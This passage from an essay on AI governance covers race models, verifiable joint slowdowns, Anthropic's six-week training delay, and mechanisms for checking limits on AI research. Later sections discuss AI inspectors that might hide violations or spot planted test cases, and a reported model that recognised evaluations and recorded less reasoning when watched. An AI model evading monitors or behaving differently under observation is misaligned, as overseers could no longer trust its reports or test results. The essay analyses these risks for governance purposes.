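The label can also lead regulators to address the wrong problem. Jha and colleagues note that the AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between the meanings of alignment. Officials who ask for an alignment audit might receive a test for bias against particular groups when they were worried that a model could copy itself to other computers, or the reverse. They can avoid this by naming the behaviour the auditor should look for.

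## How governance tools and alignment research depend on each other

Governance research and alignment research may be separate fields, but each can make the other more likely to succeed. The argument that governance can help alignment has three premises:

- aligning an advanced AI system takes effort, such as time, staff and compute;
- competition leads developers to put in less of this effort;
- commitments that rivals can check make competition less intense.

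If all three are true, tools for checking commitments can raise the chance that alignment succeeds, even though they don't change any model. In the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that relied on similar reasoning. In the letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress.

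Few people in either field dispute that alignment takes effort. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that restraint matters because progress on safety takes time. The other two premises need more support.

### A race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

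A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

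s = µ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

Competition doesn't always reduce safety in this model. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, so teams take full precautions. The finding that competition can reduce safety also depends on the assumption that precautions slow teams down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, attributes this slowdown to the cost of meeting higher technical standards. However, even in a fierce race, companies have a reason to do alignment work that improves their products. The assumption therefore applies mainly to work that customers don't notice, such as checking whether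 a model would sabotage research.

### How people and companies respond to rivals

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They paired 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. An unsafe choice also raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

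The data did not support the predictions the researchers registered in advance. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those who faced 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind seemed to have the same effect, but it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

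This is weak support for the second premise. All the players competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show that less competition would have made them more careful. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the racing model affects everyone. How players responded to their opponent's last move is more relevant to verification, because it suggests people may behave more safely when they can see a rival doing so.

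*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives more direct evidence from OpenAI, which changed its safety policy in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez also describes OpenAI pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security, so competition doesn't rule out all restraint.

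Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that other companies then become much more interested in those practices. He accepts that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead and being ahead also speeds up the field. Recruits can reward only the practices they have heard about, so the effect is probably weaker for safety work that stays inside a company.

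### What a check can change

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would in an unrestrained race, but they don't model such an agreement. The rules of their race model can still show why teams that made one would need to check on each other.

In the two-team case with µ = 1 and e = 1, each team has an expected payoff of 0.25 if they race, because it wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of its wins. If both keep a promise of complete safety, each gets 0.5. But if one team secretly lowers its safety to about 0.82 while the other keeps its promise, the first team gets 0.544 because it wins two-thirds of the time. This also raises the chance of disaster from zero to about 12%.

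Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheating team in time with probability q, and that both teams then go back to racing. Cheating pays only if

(1 − q) × 0.544 + q × 0.25 > 0.5

which means that q must be below about 15%. An imperfect check could therefore be enough. The figure is low because cheating gains so little in this example, and inspectors would have to do much better against a state that expected to gain far more.

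A check can also do harm if it reveals too much. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either team's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little, but having no information is always at least as safe as either.

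This favours inspections that show whether a developer has kept its promise but not how good its models are, such as those run on a trusted cluster that returns only a pass or a fail. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is useful to the public, but by this logic it could make Anthropic's rivals hurry.

### Why the difficulty of alignment matters

Even if verification leads developers to put more effort into alignment, the benefit depends on how hard alignment is. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates this. Let E be the total effort that goes into alignment before someone builds a dangerous system, and let D be the difficulty of the problem. The chance of success is

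P = 1 − exp(−E/D)

so D is the amount of effort that gives a 63% chance. The table shows what happens when E doubles from 5 to 10.

| Difficulty (D) | Chance of success at E = 5 | Chance of success at E = 10 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.995% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 39.3% | 63.2% | 23.9 |
| 100 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 4.6 |

In this model, doubling the effort squares the chance of failure. At D = 10, that chance falls from 0.61 to 0.37. Doubling helps little if failure is already rare, because there is little left to gain, or if failure is almost certain, because its square is still close to 1. The chance of success rises by at most 25 percentage points, which happens when it starts at 50%.

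Extra time therefore matters most if alignment is moderately hard. If it is very hard (D = 100), reaching a 63% chance of success would take 20 times the original effort. A gain of five percentage points could still be very valuable if failure would be catastrophic.

Nobody knows the real value of D, and people who want AI development to slow down disagree about it. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

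The toy model also treats all effort as equally useful. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that time may be worth more late in development, when researchers have more capable AI systems to help them.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

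The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic is continuing its other research.

If E = 5 represents two years of steady work in the toy model and D = 10, three more days would raise the chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points. But a delay can also increase the effort per day. If Anthropic moved staff and chips from capabilities to alignment for six weeks, alignment research would benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The AI Futures Project's estimate doesn't measure that benefit.

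Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new leading model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation by about two months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

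Outsiders can't easily confirm Anthropic's training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. In its October share filing, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return would want better evidence, and METR's staff inside Anthropic may be the best people to provide it.

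The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement is poor evidence that restraint costs a company less than the racing model implies. Investors could already have read about the delay, and a major index was adding the shares that day, which forces some funds to buy them.

### What a verified joint delay might add

A company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival finish first. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related argument. He opposes urging safety-minded companies to stop unilaterally because he thinks their stopping would make a good outcome less likely if no global pause followed. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi replies that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. A joint delay would largely avoid this dispute, because each developer could keep its position relative to its rivals.

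A pause under an international agreement could also last longer than one by the United States alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. A unilateral pause could therefore gain roughly a year, while an international agreement might gain years or even decades. If two years of work again amount to E = 5, one extra year would raise the chance of success from 39% to 53% at D = 10, but only from 4.9% to 7.2% at D = 100.

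Better verification would also make a joint delay less disruptive. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would stop training by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep earning money from them. Inspectors would need to distinguish serving customers from training, which they can't yet do reliably if a state is trying to deceive them. Without better verification tools, the group warns, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips to convince each other that they had stopped training.

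Verification can't make governments want an agreement. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September 2026, but President Trump rejected it and Chinese state media described it as an attempt to hold China back. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the AI Futures Project's plan for a joint pause to a fairy tale. The third premise is therefore true only in a limited sense. Reliable verification removes the fear that the other side will cheat, but governments that want to win the race have other reasons to refuse an agreement.

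### Where the extra time goes

Developers might spend the time they gain on capabilities. The chance of success in the toy model depends only on E/D, so it wouldn't change if a delay doubled the effort on alignment but companies also used the delay to design systems twice as hard to align. Amodei acknowledged the general problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that developers must use the extra time wisely.

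The AI Futures Project describes several ways this could go wrong. During a pause in training, companies could stockpile data for later, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Under a long international agreement, chips that nobody was using to improve AI could accumulate, and progress might be extremely fast if the agreement then collapsed.

A government could require companies to spend part of their compute on safety research. But regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more about the work and much of it serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project would instead require companies to publish nearly all the code and results produced with that compute. A company that used the compute for capabilities research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

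Publication could also make the safety research less relevant to companies' real models, because companies might keep their best methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them. The group suggests starting with about 5% of compute and moving to about 25% if the rule works. Its forecasts assume that even this research would advance capabilities as much as giving capabilities research another 5% of the company's compute.

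The think tank IFP proposes that governments encourage companies to shift resources if automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk. Companies would put those resources into making that research safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Serving more customers with existing AI doesn't help alignment directly, but it is easier than safety work to distinguish from capabilities research.

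### Checking limits on research

An agreement that limits only compute leaves companies free to look for better algorithms and data, so a lasting halt may have to restrict research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with such restrictions. It leaves open which research an agreement should forbid.

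| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations |
| Declared organisations that might do forbidden research | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods, monitoring what people ask models to do |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development or theft of models that can do AI research |

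Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, support verification without being checks themselves.

Research is harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so the people running a secret project would eventually want a big data centre. Inspectors at declared sites could review the code for each training run and look for relevant methods that were unknown before the agreement.

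That review would miss any method that a state used only in secret data centres, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge. For now, a secret project also needs people who can do this research, and Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. Those who join could report the project, and Scher considers whistleblowing one of the most useful mechanisms, but it will become less effective as AI replaces these researchers.

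### AI systems as inspectors

For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read all of a company's research and production code and its experiment logs, and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would seldom need to see trade secrets. But the system must be good at finding violations, resist attempts to trick it, and not try to sabotage the check.

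A reviewer's honest mistakes may matter less than they seem to. Suppose a forbidden project involves 20 changes to a company's code, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of missing each one. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses all 20 is about one in a million. But a reviewer whose goals favored the project could let every change through, and so could one that the same trick fooled every time. The reviewer's goals and resistance to manipulation, both subjects of alignment research, therefore matter more than its average accuracy.

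Inspectors could test the reviewer by planting violations, but a reviewer that recognised the planted ones could report those and hide the rest. Two rival states could also each supply a reviewer, and inspectors could follow up anything either one flagged. This would help if the reviewers had different flaws, but models trained in similar ways may have the same ones. The company would also have to trust both reviewers not to leak its code, so they would probably have to run in a trusted cluster.

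Other mechanisms also depend on safety research. For example, inspectors could allow chips to run only approved models that can't do forbidden research. Someone would first have to show that a model lacked the ability, that developers had removed it, or that they had trained the model to refuse. Scher notes that all these methods currently have serious weaknesses.

An early agreement could rely more on mechanisms that don't need trustworthy AI, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews, traditional intelligence gathering and signed statements from employees. Scher considers these straightforward to introduce. They could give alignment researchers time to build better reviewers, although signed statements would do little against a very capable violator.

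### Deciding when to lift the limits

Proposals for a halt often say that it should last until developers can build more advanced AI safely, so the parties need a way to decide when that is. They can't rely on a low misbehaviour score if the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, but the company released it.

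An agreement with a weak test could end too early because a dangerous model passed, or continue indefinitely because no result would satisfy everyone. A state that expected the limits never to end would have less reason to sign and more reason to cheat.

A promise to stop has the same weakness as a promise to resume. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to find out in time.

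The AI Futures Project has considered a rule based on estimated risk, under which each company could add, for example, an average of 1% a month to the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies each adding that much would bring the total risk to 40% in about 17 months. The group admits that this total is enormously high and that companies would pressure the assessors. It also notes that the rule would require numerical estimates of risk, and that METR's risk report on the leading companies contains none.

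In the meantime, Amodei wants governments to block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match, whereas Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies spend on AI research. Lifland's approach seems better while alignment tests are weak, because inspectors can measure compute more reliably than they can judge whether a model is safe. Under Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity, developers would also need evidence that exceeding the limits was safe.

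But a compute limit provides no way to tell when to lift it. Negotiators could set a date for reviewing the limit and fund research on alignment tests until then. If the tests were no better by that date, the parties would have to either extend the limit or lift it without knowing whether that was safe.
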